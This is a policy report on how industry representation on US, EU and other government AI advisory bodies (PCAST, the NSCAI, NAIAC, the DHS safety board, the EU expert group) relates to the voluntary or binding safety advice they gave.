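# How the makeup of government AI advisory bodies shapes the safety advice they give

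## Government advisory bodies and the question of who sits on them

In October 2026 a White House task force on artificial intelligence agreed to commission a report on AI risk from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), the US president's outside science panel. The report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability", according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). Most of the council's members were technology executives, based on the March roster in *White House Announces PCAST Members* (Taylor, 2026).

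PCAST is an advisory body, meaning a panel, board, council or commission that advises a government but cannot make binding decisions. Many of the people who know most about the most capable AI models work for the companies that train them (frontier developers), own shares in those companies or receive research funding from them. A government that seeks expert advisers will therefore often get people with a stake in the outcome. It is harder than it looks to find out whether this changes the advice, mostly because of how people get onto these bodies.

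### What the bodies are for

In the United States, the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 (FACA) governs groups that advise the executive branch and have at least one member from outside the federal government. Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024), in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, an overview written for Congress, counted 1,021 such committees in fiscal year 2023. Congress had required 58% of them by statute, presidents had ordered 3%, and the rest existed at the discretion of agencies. The health department had 264 committees and the housing department had three. In an earlier count, the median committee had 16 members. The Congressional Research Service's *Creating a Federal Advisory Committee in the Executive Branch* (2016) gives examples of subjects as different as trade help for small businesses and which drugs best treat arthritis pain.

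Officials set up advisory bodies to get ideas and technical knowledge that their own staff lack, and to hear from the people a policy will affect. A committee gives officials somewhere to take a controversial subject, and it can save work for civil servants and Congress, as a Congressional Research Service briefing points out. Officials may also use a committee to postpone a hard decision.

A committee submits its recommendations to the officer or agency named in its charter, which can adopt all, some or none of them. *Federal Advisory Committees* (2023), the U.S. Code chapter that contains the text of FACA, always leaves the decision to the official. If a committee that advises the president publishes its report, the president has a year to send Congress either proposals for action or reasons for inaction, but this requirement does not apply to other committees' reports.

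A biased panel does harm only if somebody acts on its recommendations without correcting for the bias. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal agency that studies government procedure, argued in *Conflict of Interest Requirements for Federal Advisory Committees* (1989) that how strict conflict rules should be depends on the committee's role and on the decision-maker's ability to discount a member's bias. An official who knows that chipmakers wrote the chapter on chip exports can allow for their interests, but an official with no AI experts on staff will have trouble doing the same for a chapter on how to test a frontier model.

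### How a person gets a seat, and loses it

The current rule, the eCFR's *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2025), bars a committee from meeting until officials have filed its charter. The charter states the committee's objectives and scope, the likely number of members, the expertise they need and the legal category in which they will serve. Much of the selection happens when officials write this document. An official who lists "experience in training large AI models" as required expertise has already narrowed the candidates to current and former employees of a few companies.

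Congress sometimes goes further and specifies what kinds of people must hold the seats. It required the Advisory Commission on Childhood Vaccines to have nine appointed members: three health professionals, three members of the public and three attorneys. At least two of the public members must be legal representatives of children who suffered a vaccine-related injury or death. One attorney must have experience representing injured people, and another must have experience representing vaccine manufacturers.

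The agency next looks for candidates, and FACA prescribes no method for doing so. Some agencies publish a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, inviting anyone to nominate candidates, as the Agriculture Department did for its Grain Inspection Advisory Committee. Until recently, an agency that set up a committee at its own discretion also had to submit a plan for balancing the membership. The General Services Administration (GSA), which oversees the system, rewrote the rule in December 2025. Agencies must now describe their selection criteria when they justify the committee, and "should" conduct broad outreach once they have decided which points of view they need. GSA's *Aligning the Federal Management Regulation (FMR) With the Administration's Deregulatory Priorities* (2025) presents the change as streamlining. The process was shorter for PCAST, which Donald Trump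 created by executive order and whose first members he appointed, according to the White House's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026) page.

Then officials vet the candidates, and how closely they look depends on the category. Most outside members fall into one of two.

A special government employee is a temporary federal employee, paid or unpaid, who serves for at most 130 days in any 365. The government ethics guide *Advisory Committee Members* says their job is to exercise their own best judgment on the government's behalf, free from conflicts of interest. Some are industry leaders who advise the US defense secretary. The DoD Standards of Conduct Office's *An Ethics Guide for Special Government Employees, Including Consultants and Experts* acknowledges that many such advisers keep their ties to defense companies, and warns them about the conflicts that may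 follow. Special government employees must disclose their finances, and the health department's leaflet *Overview of the Ethics Rules for Special Government Employees* tells them to stay away from meetings until their disclosure form has been reviewed. If the reviewer finds a conflict, the member may have to sell a holding or withdraw from the matter (recusal), unless an official grants a waiver.

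A representative member speaks for an outside group. For example, an agency might appoint a union officer to give the union's view, or a trade-association executive to speak for chipmakers. Everyone expects these members to be partial. They are not government employees, so agencies do not review them for conflicts of interest, as Stuessy and Marchsteiner explain.

A member's legal category can matter more than who the member is. If the law that created a committee doesn't specify the category, agency officials choose it based on factors such as whether the member is paid and speaks for the government. An executive from a frontier developer could in principle be appointed as either a special government employee or a representative. A special government employee would have to disclose shares in the company and might have to sit out a discussion of licensing, while a representative could keep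 the shares and argue the company's case against licensing.

Unless a statute provides otherwise, the agency head or the president makes the final choice of members, sets their terms and can remove them, since members serve "at the pleasure of" whoever appointed them.

Appointers can also change who is eligible. In October 2017 Scott Pruitt, then head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), cited independence when he barred anyone who held an EPA research grant from the agency's advisory committees. Elizabeth Anne Sheppard, a biostatistician on its clean-air panel, gave up her role in a $3 million grant to keep her seat. Saylor's *Memorandum and Order on Motion to Dismiss* (2019), a federal judge's ruling in the lawsuit that followed, sets out the directive's four principles, which concern agency grants, state, tribal and local officials, geography, and rotation. None of them mentions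 money from regulated companies. Barack Obama had excluded a different group in 2010, when he cited the undue influence of special interests and told agencies to stop appointing registered lobbyists. His memorandum still allowed the executives who employ lobbyists to serve.

### What would count as an effect

An industry-heavy panel that recommends light regulation proves nothing by itself, because a panel of professors might have recommended the same. Composition has an effect when the advice differs from what another plausible panel would have given on the same question and the same evidence. In symbols, write $A(P, q, e)$ for the advice that panel $P$ gives on question $q$ after seeing evidence $e$. Composition matters if

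$$A(P, q, e) \neq A(P', q, e)$$

for some other panel $P'$ that the government could realistically have appointed. "Evidence" here means the papers and testimony put before the panel; what members already carry in their heads belongs to $P$. Nothing in the definition makes the difference a bad one. The panel with more industry members might give different advice because it understands the problem better.

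Nobody can observe $A(P', q, e)$. Observers can usually see only a different panel that a different official picked at a different time and asked a different question. The official who picks the members also often wants a certain answer already, which can influence both $P$ and $q$. The panel's makeup may then reflect what the official wanted and have little influence of its own on the advice.

PCAST's advice may reflect the purpose it was given as well as who sits on it. If its report recommends voluntary measures (pledges and guidelines that companies may choose not to follow) and avoids binding ones (licensing, mandatory testing and liability), critics will blame the executives on the council. But thirteen physicists chosen by the same White House for the same purpose might well have made the same recommendations. The White House describes that purpose as advice on "strengthening American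 leadership" in science and technology, and David Sacks, named as the council's co-chair, wrote in March that it would help America win in AI. *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), a news-agency report from early October, suggested that the body commissioning the study had a leaning too.

It can also be hard to tell what the official wants. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting. Stan also quotes its leaders warning AI companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", and describes plans for a system through which companies would report breaches and other incidents. Researchers who code this administration as simply "against regulation" will misclassify some of its panels.

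"Symptom" can also mean two things here, with different consequences for reform. First, an official may get the desired answer by controlling the question and the proceedings. At an ordinary agency committee, a federal officer calls or approves every meeting, approves the agenda and may adjourn. At a presidential committee, the officer has all of these powers except approval of the agenda. If this control produces the answer, swapping the members would change little. Second, the official may pick people who already believe the desired answer. In that case the members do cause the advice, and different members would write a different report, but the official could still ignore it.

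To isolate the effect of membership, a researcher needs to compare panels with different members but the same appointer and question. Individual votes within one panel come close, since all the members faced the same question and heard the same presentations, but they can't show what the panel would have concluded without some of those members. Comparing separate panels that took up the same scientific question also comes close, because the whole membership differs, but the sponsor usually differs too.

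### How members could change the advice

The most innocent way a panel's makeup shapes its advice is through what its members know. Someone who has run safety tests on a frontier model knows which tests take few resources and which ones a developer could game. A panel without such a person may recommend something unworkable or overlook a danger that insiders discuss informally. Members' knowledge can make the advice stricter as easily as laxer.

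Members' own interests can also shape their advice. A licensing law might delay a member's company by a year, or it might shut out the company's smaller rivals, so self-interest doesn't always favor less regulation. Disclosure, recusal and forced sales of shares are meant to limit the effect of self-interest, and they do little about the other ways a body's makeup shapes its advice.

Members also influence each other. If an admired scientist from a company persuades four undecided colleagues who have no industry ties, all five will vote the same way, and a comparison of votes by industry tie will show no difference despite the scientist's large influence. Recusing the scientist from the vote won't undo that influence if they have already spoken.

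The last channel is what members leave off the agenda, either on purpose or because it never occurs to them. If nobody on a panel considers a pause in AI development a realistic option, the panel will probably not discuss one, even to reject it. A study of votes is least able to detect this channel, because no dissent or split vote records the omission, and it may not show at all in a unanimous report.

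### Industry ties, and other ways to lean

An industry tie is a material link between a member and a company the advice would affect. Employment is the most obvious kind. Shares can matter more, because a founder, an early employee or a venture capitalist may hold a stake worth many times a salary, and may keep it long after leaving. Consulting and board fees are smaller and easier to overlook. The affected companies include AI developers as well as the chipmakers and data-center operators that lose business if developers slow down.

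Company funding of academics is harder to spot than direct employment, because a professor whose group receives grants, free computing time or early access to models is still listed as a professor. Prospective jobs are even harder to spot. An ethics form can record a signed offer, but a young researcher who hopes to join a frontier developer next year has nothing to declare. This report counts a panel as industry-heavy if at least half its members are employed by, lead or invest in affected companies. That count leaves out research funding and hoped-for jobs, so it will tend to understate how closely a panel is tied to the industry.

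A panel with no industry ties can still be biased. If most of its members depend on one or two philanthropic funders with firm views about catastrophic risk, they have reasons to please those funders, much as a consultant has reasons to please a client. Academic background can skew a panel even when no money is involved. Researchers who study discrimination by today's algorithms and researchers who study loss of control over future ones may rank the same dangers in opposite orders, so whoever appoints mostly from one group partly determines the panel's ranking. Members who serve at the appointer's pleasure also have strong reasons to show political loyalty. The same member can easily have both industry ties and political loyalty, as when a president appoints executives who are also supporters. A study that records only the member's employer will then attribute advice to the company's influence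 even if the member gave it to please the president.

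## US federal AI bodies: who sat on them and what they advised

Since 2018, four federal bodies have had the job of advising the US government on advanced AI. The share of seats held by people from companies ranged from two in five on the earliest body to more than two in three on the latest. The bodies also differed in who appointed their members, from congressional committee leaders to the president.

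### The three bodies set up before 2025

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in August 2018 through the annual defense bill. It was to consider the "methods and means necessary to advance the development of artificial intelligence" for national security. The Republican and Democratic leaders of six congressional committees chose 12 of its 15 members, the defense secretary chose two and the commerce secretary chose one.

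Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired the commission. Its other industry members were Oracle's Safra Catz, Amazon's Andy Jassy, Microsoft's Eric Horvitz, Google's Andrew Moore and the venture capitalist Gilman Louie. The remaining nine members came from universities, research institutes, earlier government jobs and In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit that invests on behalf of US intelligence agencies. Industry held fewer than half of the 15 seats, so the commission doesn't count as industry-heavy, although Schmidt's role as chair probably gave industry more influence than its share of seats.

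The commissioners wrote in their final report of March 2021 that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era." Most of the report's several hundred pages deal with spending, recruitment and rivalry with China. Its safety advice mainly concerned the government's own use of AI. The commissioners wanted the United States to affirm publicly that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". They also wanted Congress to require risk and impact assessments for AI systems that the intelligence agencies, the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security use on Americans.

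The commissioners proposed binding rules for private companies only in trade, where they asked for tighter export controls on the equipment that China needs to make advanced chips. None of them worked for a company that sold such equipment, so the commissioners from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle could endorse a legal restriction that applied to other companies. Their recommendation does not prove that they would have accepted a restriction on their own products.

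Critics of the commission focused on its chair, Schmidt. CNBC reported in 2022 that he had invested in AI start-ups while leading it. The best argument for the roster is that in 2018 hardly anyone in government had built AI systems on the scale that the members' companies had.

Congress also created the National AI Advisory Committee, through the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which required the commerce secretary to draw members from universities, companies, civil society and federal laboratories. Of the first 27 members, named in 2022, 13 worked for companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, IBM and Anthropic. Another, Victoria Espinel, headed the software industry's trade association. Seven were university researchers, and six came from nonprofits and the labor movement. Companies had 48% of the seats, or 52% counting Espinel. The roster seems to have drawn less criticism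 than those of the other bodies, perhaps because each group named in the law had at least a few allies on it.

In its first-year report, from May 2023, the committee told the government to "support public and private adoption" of the AI Risk Management Framework. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote this voluntary guide to finding and reducing AI risks. The committee also wanted more resources for the agencies that enforce civil rights law where AI is involved, which would strengthen enforcement of existing legal duties without adding new ones. In November 2023 it recommended a system for reporting harm from AI, similar to those doctors use to report the side effects of drugs.

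Alejandro Mayorkas, Joe Biden's homeland security secretary, named the 22 members of the AI Safety and Security Board in April 2024. Ten ran technology companies. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Sundar Pichai of Alphabet, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Lisa Su of AMD. Three more ran Delta Air Lines, Occidental Petroleum and the arms maker Northrop Grumman. Civil rights and policy groups had five seats, public officials had three, and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li was the only academic.

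Critics objected that the board let chief executives advise on the safety of their own products. Mayorkas, who deliberately left out social media companies, included the companies that build AI and the operators of airlines and pipelines because they would have to carry out the advice. That is a fair reason for voluntary measures, which fail if companies ignore them. It is much weaker for binding measures, since a company has to obey a licensing law whether or not its chief executive helped write it. Someone who picks members because their cooperation is necessary has more or less assumed that the advice will be voluntary.

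In November 2024 the department published a framework, developed with the board, that divides responsibilities for AI in critical infrastructure among cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and government. Under the framework, developers should "evaluate dangerous capabilities of AI models", test for bias and weaknesses, and support independent assessments of models that pose heightened risks. Cloud providers should set up ways to report suspicious activity. The framework is voluntary and has no penalties for ignoring it.

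### What happened to them after January 2025

The national security commission had finished its work in 2021, as Congress had planned, but the homeland security board ended abruptly. On January 20, 2025, Donald Trump revoked the Biden executive order that had called for the board, and the department's new acting head ended all memberships on its advisory committees. The stated reason was to stop the misuse of resources. Because the dismissals covered every committee, they are weak evidence of what the new administration thought of the AI framework.

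The president could not abolish the National AI Advisory Committee by order because it was created by statute, but its members still have to be appointed. The first members' three-year terms ended in the spring of 2025, and the committee appears to have been inactive since. Both bodies are part of a broader pattern. *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (Riddle, 2026) reports that the government has dismissed hundreds of outside science advisers since Trump took office.

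NIST's AI consortium continued, but with a different task. NIST launched it in February 2024 with more than 200 organizations, including the largest AI developers, universities and civil society groups. Its members help NIST develop tests and guidelines but do not vote on policy, so it falls outside the comparison of the four bodies. In March 2025, Wired reported that NIST had sent members a new cooperation agreement that removed references to AI safety, responsible AI and AI fairness, and added a request for work on reducing "ideological bias". Most of the membership stayed the same, so if the consortium's later work pays less attention to safety, its makeup cannot be the explanation.

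### The 2026 PCAST roster

Trump reestablished PCAST in January 2025. The White House promised up to 24 members from industry, academia and government in *President Donald J. Trump Launches PCAST* (2025). The executive order required them to have "diverse perspectives and expertise in science, technology, education, and innovation", as quoted in AERA's *President Trump Announces Appointments to Science and Technology Advisory Council* (2026). The council then had no members for fourteen months. In February 2026, Foushee (2026) and other members of Congress wrote to its two co-chairs asking for more transparency about the council.

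The first 13 names came in March. Seven of them lead, led or helped to found large technology companies:

- Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Lisa Su of AMD, which compete in AI chips
- Michael Dell of Dell Technologies, which sells AI servers
- Larry Ellison and Safra Catz of Oracle, which rents out computing power
- Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Sergey Brin of Google's parent Alphabet, both of which train frontier models

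Marc Andreessen and Fred Ehrsam are investors. Jacob DeWitte runs the nuclear power company Oklo, and Bob Mumgaard runs Commonwealth Fusion Systems. David Friedberg heads an investment firm that specializes in agriculture and biotechnology. The only university scientist is John Martinis, a Nobel laureate in physics at the University of California, Santa Barbara.

R&D World (2026) listed the members' business interests. Nvidia had revenue of $216 billion in the previous year, nearly 90% of it from data centers and AI. Oracle's partnership with OpenAI is worth more than $300 billion over five years. Andreessen's firm manages over $90 billion and has invested in OpenAI, xAI and the French developer Mistral. DeWitte's shares in Oklo alone were worth about $513 million, and Oklo has a deal to supply Meta's data centers with 1.2 gigawatts of power. Even Martinis co-founded a quantum computing start-up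 and is its chief technology officer.

Nine of the 13 members (69%) lead, invest in, or have founded or helped to run companies that develop AI or supply its hardware and computing power. That is well above the threshold for an industry-heavy panel. Including the two energy executives, whose customers include or may come to include AI data centers, would raise the share to 85%. The members' interests also align on some questions. If a recommendation slowed data center construction, Nvidia could lose sales, Oracle could lose rental income and Oklo could lose a customer, so the members couldn't be expected to check each other's bias on that subject as rivals might on others.

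Earlier councils, including Trump's first, had a different makeup. Taylor reported that eight of the 15 people who served in Trump's first term were university scientists. Scientific American's *Trump's new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires* excludes the chair and counts seven of 13, also just over half. Under Biden, 19 of 28 members were academic researchers. Two-thirds of Biden's members, including the co-chairs, belonged to the National Academies, according to Mervis (2026) in *Trump's New Science Panel Is Stuffed With High-Tech Billionaires*. Comparing Trump's two councils is more informative than comparing his with Biden's because the president is the same. However, the comparison doesn't control for changes in his priorities, and the first council received no comparable request to report on the control of AI models.

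The kind of industry member has also changed. Taylor found that only two of the seven industry members in Trump's first term were chief executives, and the other five were heads of research or chief technology officers. A head of research is likely to know which safety tests work and where they fail, while a chief executive is more likely to know what a rule would cost and usually owns more of the company. Replacing heads of research with chief executives plausibly gives a panel less technical knowledge and a larger financial stake, even if the number of industry members stays the same.

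The council has stronger technical credentials than "billionaires and one scientist" suggests. Su, DeWitte and Mumgaard hold doctorates from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Brin, Huang and Su belong to the National Academy of Engineering (National Academies, *NAE Members Appointed to President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology*, 2026). Laura Greene, a physicist who served on Biden's council, called Martinis and Su "outstanding, both in science and technology".

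FABBS's *Trump Appoints Tech Moguls to PCAST* (2026), from a federation of behavioral and brain science societies, conveys a wider worry among scientists that the council will put technological interests ahead of scientific ones. Scientific American quoted Vaughan Cooper, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Pittsburgh, who complained, "Not a single biologist". Seven months later, the White House asked the council to assess biosecurity.

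The administration defended the roster mostly in terms of national competition. Michael Kratsios, co-chair of the council and director of the White House science office, said that it "unites America's brightest minds". Kenny Evans, a science policy specialist at Rice University, told Scientific American that a council's membership has historically reflected the president's priorities, and that this one, with its expertise in AI, quantum technology and fusion, was about what one would expect from the Trump administration.

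The members may also do less of the writing than a reader would assume. According to Scientific American, subcommittees do most of PCAST's work, and staff at the Science and Technology Policy Institute, a federally funded research center in Washington, largely prepare its reports. Thirteen busy executives are unlikely to draft a chapter on pathogen screening. They can still decide which draft recommendations survive, so a researcher tracing their influence would need the drafts as well as the final text.

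The March announcement left 11 of the council's 24 seats open, and the White House said it would name more members "in the near future". It is unclear whether the president has filled those seats, and in late October the White House still described him as having appointed the council's "first members". If all 11 went to people without industry ties, nine of the 24 members (38%) would have the ties counted above, a slightly smaller share than on the national security commission.

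### The advice, coded

No published study appears to have coded these bodies' safety advice, so the table's coding is original to this report. It covers the national security commission's final report, the National AI Advisory Committee's first-year report and its recommendation on reporting harm, and the homeland security framework. For binding measures, the cell shows who would have to comply. "None" means that those documents contain no main recommendation on the subject aimed at AI developers.

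| | National Security Commission on AI | National AI Advisory Committee | Homeland security board | PCAST, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appointed | Congressional leaders (12), cabinet secretaries (3) | Commerce secretary | Homeland security secretary | President |
| Members | 15 | 27 | 22 | 13 |
| Companies and investors | 6 | 13 | 13 | 12 |
| Universities and research institutes | 5 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
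| Nonprofits, labor and trade associations | 0 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Current or former officials, In-Q-Tel | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Share from affected companies | 40% | 48% | 59% | 69% |
| Testing | Binding on some federal agencies | Voluntary | Voluntary | No report yet |
| Incident reporting | None | Government system for reports of harm | Voluntary | No report yet |
| Liability | None | None | None | No report yet |
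| Licensing of AI models | None | None | None | No report yet |
| Security | Binding on exporters of chipmaking equipment | Voluntary | Voluntary | No report yet |

For the homeland security board, the share of members from affected companies includes airline, oil and defense executives, because the board's framework gave duties to infrastructure operators as well as developers. Without those three, the share would be 45%, and the board would no longer be industry-heavy. For PCAST, the share excludes the three executives in energy, agriculture and biotechnology.

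None of the three finished bodies recommended licensing, new liability or mandatory testing for frontier developers. The measures they advised for developers were voluntary, whether companies held 40% or 59% of the seats. On a quick reading, this suggests that membership makes little difference.

The evidence is far too weak to support that conclusion. All three bodies had a large industry presence, and the federal government did not appoint a panel with very few company members, which would be the informative case. If members want a unanimous report, a handful of executives may be enough to keep licensing out of it. Panels with 40% and 59% industry membership would then give the same result, though a panel with 5% might give a different one.

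Differences in timing and mandate also make it harder to tell how membership shaped the advice. The national security commission reported in March 2021, twenty months before ChatGPT came out, when few people in Washington were discussing licenses for AI models. Its mandate was to advance AI. The commerce committee advised on a federal program built around research and voluntary standards. The homeland security department had no general power to license AI developers, so its board had an obvious reason to write guidance that companies could adopt at once. A panel of civil rights lawyers with the same assignment might also have written guidance, though its contents would probably have differed.

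The effect of who appointed the members is also hard to separate from the effect of who the members were. Biden's officials picked the members of two of the three bodies, and the Biden White House had itself chosen voluntary commitments from AI companies as its first step in 2023. Three finished reports are too few to show whether the members, the mandate or the administration's existing policy led the bodies to favor voluntary measures. The coding also reflects one reader's judgment. A stricter coder might exclude the export controls as trade policy, and the commission would then have recommended no binding measures on private companies.

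A few people have served on more than one body. Catz was on the national security commission and is now on PCAST. Huang and Su, also now on PCAST, were on the homeland security board, whose framework supported independent assessments of high-risk models. If PCAST's report omits even a voluntary version of that advice, Huang's and Su's employers cannot fully explain the omission, since both held the same jobs in 2024. The absence of the civil rights groups, the new president or the passage of two years would be more likely explanations.

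### What the White House asked for, and what it did meanwhile

The request to PCAST came from the White House's AI task force, which the administration calls the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Clayton said that the president wanted the country to keep its lead in superintelligence and to put Americans' interests first, according to a Wall Street Journal excerpt in Political Wire's *New AI Czar Unveils Goals* (2026). The vice chairs are Emil Michael, Andrew Ferguson and Scott Kupor. Before joining the government, Kupor was a managing partner at the venture capital firm of Andreessen, who will help write the report that Kupor helped commission. The force has no statutory authority (Stan, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026).

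The task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the federal government's responsibility for them. According to Gold, the 120 days began when the task force adopted its charter on October 15, so they end in mid-February 2027. At the same meeting, the task force commissioned the PCAST report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and model control.

The council had apparently not yet met. More than two weeks later, AIP's *The Week of Nov 2, 2026* (2026), a science policy newsletter, listed its first meeting as still to come. The report does not seem to have appeared by early December, so this council has no advice to compare with its membership. If the task force wants to use the findings in its own report, PCAST has roughly three months from that first meeting to cover three large subjects. A short deadline tends to make the council rely more on staff and on what its members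 already believe.

The third subject, model control and accountability, will be the most revealing because it concerns the duties of companies such as Meta and Alphabet toward their own models. On cybersecurity and biosecurity, these members can more easily recommend strict measures that place little burden on themselves, such as better defenses at hospitals or screening by companies that sell synthetic DNA. Whether a binding measure in the eventual report is evidence of independence therefore depends on who would have to comply with it.

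Some members could reach the White House without going through the council. On September 29, 2026, the White House signed an accord on AI safety with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. According to a source in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026), Zuckerberg had begun thinking about what became the accord at a state dinner the week before. He was a PCAST member by then, but the council had not yet met, and the account describes personal access to the president's circle, which removing him from PCAST would not have ended.

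The accord also settled part of the question in advance. At its launch, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Three of the six signatories (Google, Meta and Nvidia) have a founder or chief executive on PCAST, and Andreessen's firm has invested in a fourth, OpenAI. When the council takes up accountability, these members will assess an arrangement their own companies helped make. A recommendation to keep the accord voluntary could then reflect at least three things: the members' interests, their honest judgment that it is working, and the known wishes of the president, who can remove them.

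The accord contained four commitments without dates. The task force then met the companies and obtained deadlines, which *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

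On paper, this commitment goes further than the 2024 homeland security framework, which encouraged independent assessments but didn't get any company to promise one by a set date. Officials negotiated it directly with companies, without published advice from an outside panel. Government pressure, public concern and the companies' own worries about their models could each have contributed. Advisory panels are only one way that companies and governments arrive at safety measures, and perhaps a minor one.

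The task force has kept working on incident reporting without waiting for PCAST. Constantin (2026) wrote in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* that in November it discussed how to get critical sectors to report cyberattacks that use AI. The law that underpins sharing information about cyberattacks was due to expire in December. PCAST's first subject overlaps with this work, so its advice on reporting may arrive after officials have decided.

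To correct for a panel's bias, officials need technical staff with some independence. The government's main source of such staff is the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the successor to the AI Safety Institute. The center's officials were asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Closer contact could help the White House spot technical errors in PCAST's report, but it could also make the center's staff less willing to contradict a council the president appointed.

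## AI bodies in Europe, the United Nations, Canada and California

All the US federal bodies that finished their work had many members from companies, so their records cannot show what a panel with few company members would advise. The United Nations and California have appointed such panels. The European Union's first AI panel had about as many industry members as the American ones, but several of its members later publicly described how they fought over the text.

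### The EU expert group and its "red lines"

The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up its High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence in June 2018 to write ethics guidelines for people who build or use AI, and then to recommend policies and investments to governments. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, was one of the 52 members. In *AI at the service of society* (2019), a set of slides for the European Parliament, he counted 23 members from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society.

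Companies held 44% of the seats. Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, also counted trade associations and got 26 members, exactly half. Whether the group was industry-heavy therefore depends on whether trade associations count as industry. EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022) found that at least nine of the academics and civil society members belonged to institutions with funding ties to large technology companies. Adding those nine to EUobserver's own count of business members gives 35 of 56 people, or 63%. That is a generous measure of industry influence, because a grant to a university may never reach the professor who sits on the panel.

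The Commission invited so many companies because the second document would cover investment and business as well as ethics. *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission* (Breton, 2022) told the European Parliament that the group needed companies of different sizes from different sectors. According to EUobserver, internal documents show that the Commission originally planned for fewer members from companies and more from civil society.

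The group asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to draw up "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. Their list included research on autonomous weapons, scoring of citizens, automatic identification of people by their faces, and AI systems that operate in disguise. EUobserver reported that the group's chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former Nokia executive, later told Metzinger to remove any reference to "non-negotiable" uses. Metzinger said industry members had given an ultimatum: "this word will not be in the document, or we are leaving."

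The draft the group published in December 2018 listed "critical concerns" rather than "red lines". A Microsoft director wrote that the group had "taken the right approach" in making that choice, according to *The Rules Governing AI Are Being Shaped by Tech Firms* (2021), a copy of a Wired article. Microsoft had no seat of its own in the group but belonged to the trade association DigitalEurope, which had one.

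Metzinger lost this argument, so his account calls for some caution, but another member, Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organization BEUC, supports it. She told Klöver and Fanta that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of DigitalEurope, had made sure the term disappeared. Bonefeld-Dahl would not comment to them on the claim. She told Wired that the group's work was balanced, and she praised its "very diverse" membership in DigitalEurope's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019).

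Other members saw less of a contest between two camps. Hasselbalch, in *A human centric approach to AI*, agreed that there had been a struggle over how to balance risks and opportunities, but thought public accounts of "industry" against "civil society" were too simple because each side had competing interests of its own. Hasselbalch, who co-founded a Danish data ethics organization, judged the negotiation a success. A Zalando employee helped to write the red lines, and the other members refused when Google's representative proposed pasting part of Google's own ethics guidelines into the text.

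The red lines partly survived in the final guidelines, under which certain rights are absolute and an AI system "should not proceed in that form" if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists. Unlike a list of forbidden uses, however, this clause leaves each company to decide whether its own product has reached the limit. In an article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger called the guidelines "lukewarm" but also the best in the world on the subject.

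Nathalie Smuha, who coordinated the group for the Commission, gave the strongest defense of the process in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019). She pointed out that the group adopted the text by consensus, so no set of stakeholders could impose its views. Every member signed, and nobody used the right to publish a dissent. But a consensus rule also makes a threat to walk out very effective, because a bloc can get other members' wording removed even if it can't get its own adopted. The group could have voted if consensus had failed, but companies and trade associations held half the seats, so supporters of the red lines couldn't be sure of winning.

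### What the academics removed

The group also cut a section that bears more directly on AI safety, in which Metzinger and others described long-term risks, including AI systems that become intelligent enough to act independently of people. Klöver and Fanta report that two members, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw if those concerns stayed in. The final guidelines have only a footnote, which records that some members took such risks seriously and "many others" thought them unrealistic.

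Dignum and Floridi were both academics. Google and Microsoft funded Floridi's laboratory at Oxford, though he told EUobserver that funders had no influence on this advisory work. Many AI researchers without such funding also considered the subject science fiction in 2019. Smuha writes that on the most controversial points, including this one, the dividing lines between members "often did not at all reflect the stakeholder groups". The members argued about it until the last hour of their last meeting. Classifying members only by employer would not explain the most important omission in the group's safety advice.

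### The same members, asked a different question

The Commission had asked for voluntary guidelines, so their being voluntary does not prove that an industry-heavy panel gives weak advice, although critics often cite it as proof.

In June 2019, less than three months later, essentially the same people delivered their policy recommendations, and this time they could propose laws. They called for a ban on mass scoring of individuals (ALLAI's *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*). They also wanted to require companies and agencies that deploy AI to disclose that a system is not human (JURIST's *EU policy experts recommending limiting AI surveillance* (2019)). For systems that significantly affect people's lives, they asked governments to consider mandatory traceability, auditability and oversight before use. Smuha adds that they wanted the EU to explore binding rules for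 the "critical concerns", what remained of Metzinger's list.

This is a better test than most comparisons of panels because the appointer and nearly all the members stayed the same while the assignment changed. The panel's recommendations went from voluntary measures to partly binding ones. Whether a panel recommends binding measures can therefore depend heavily on whether anyone asks for them.

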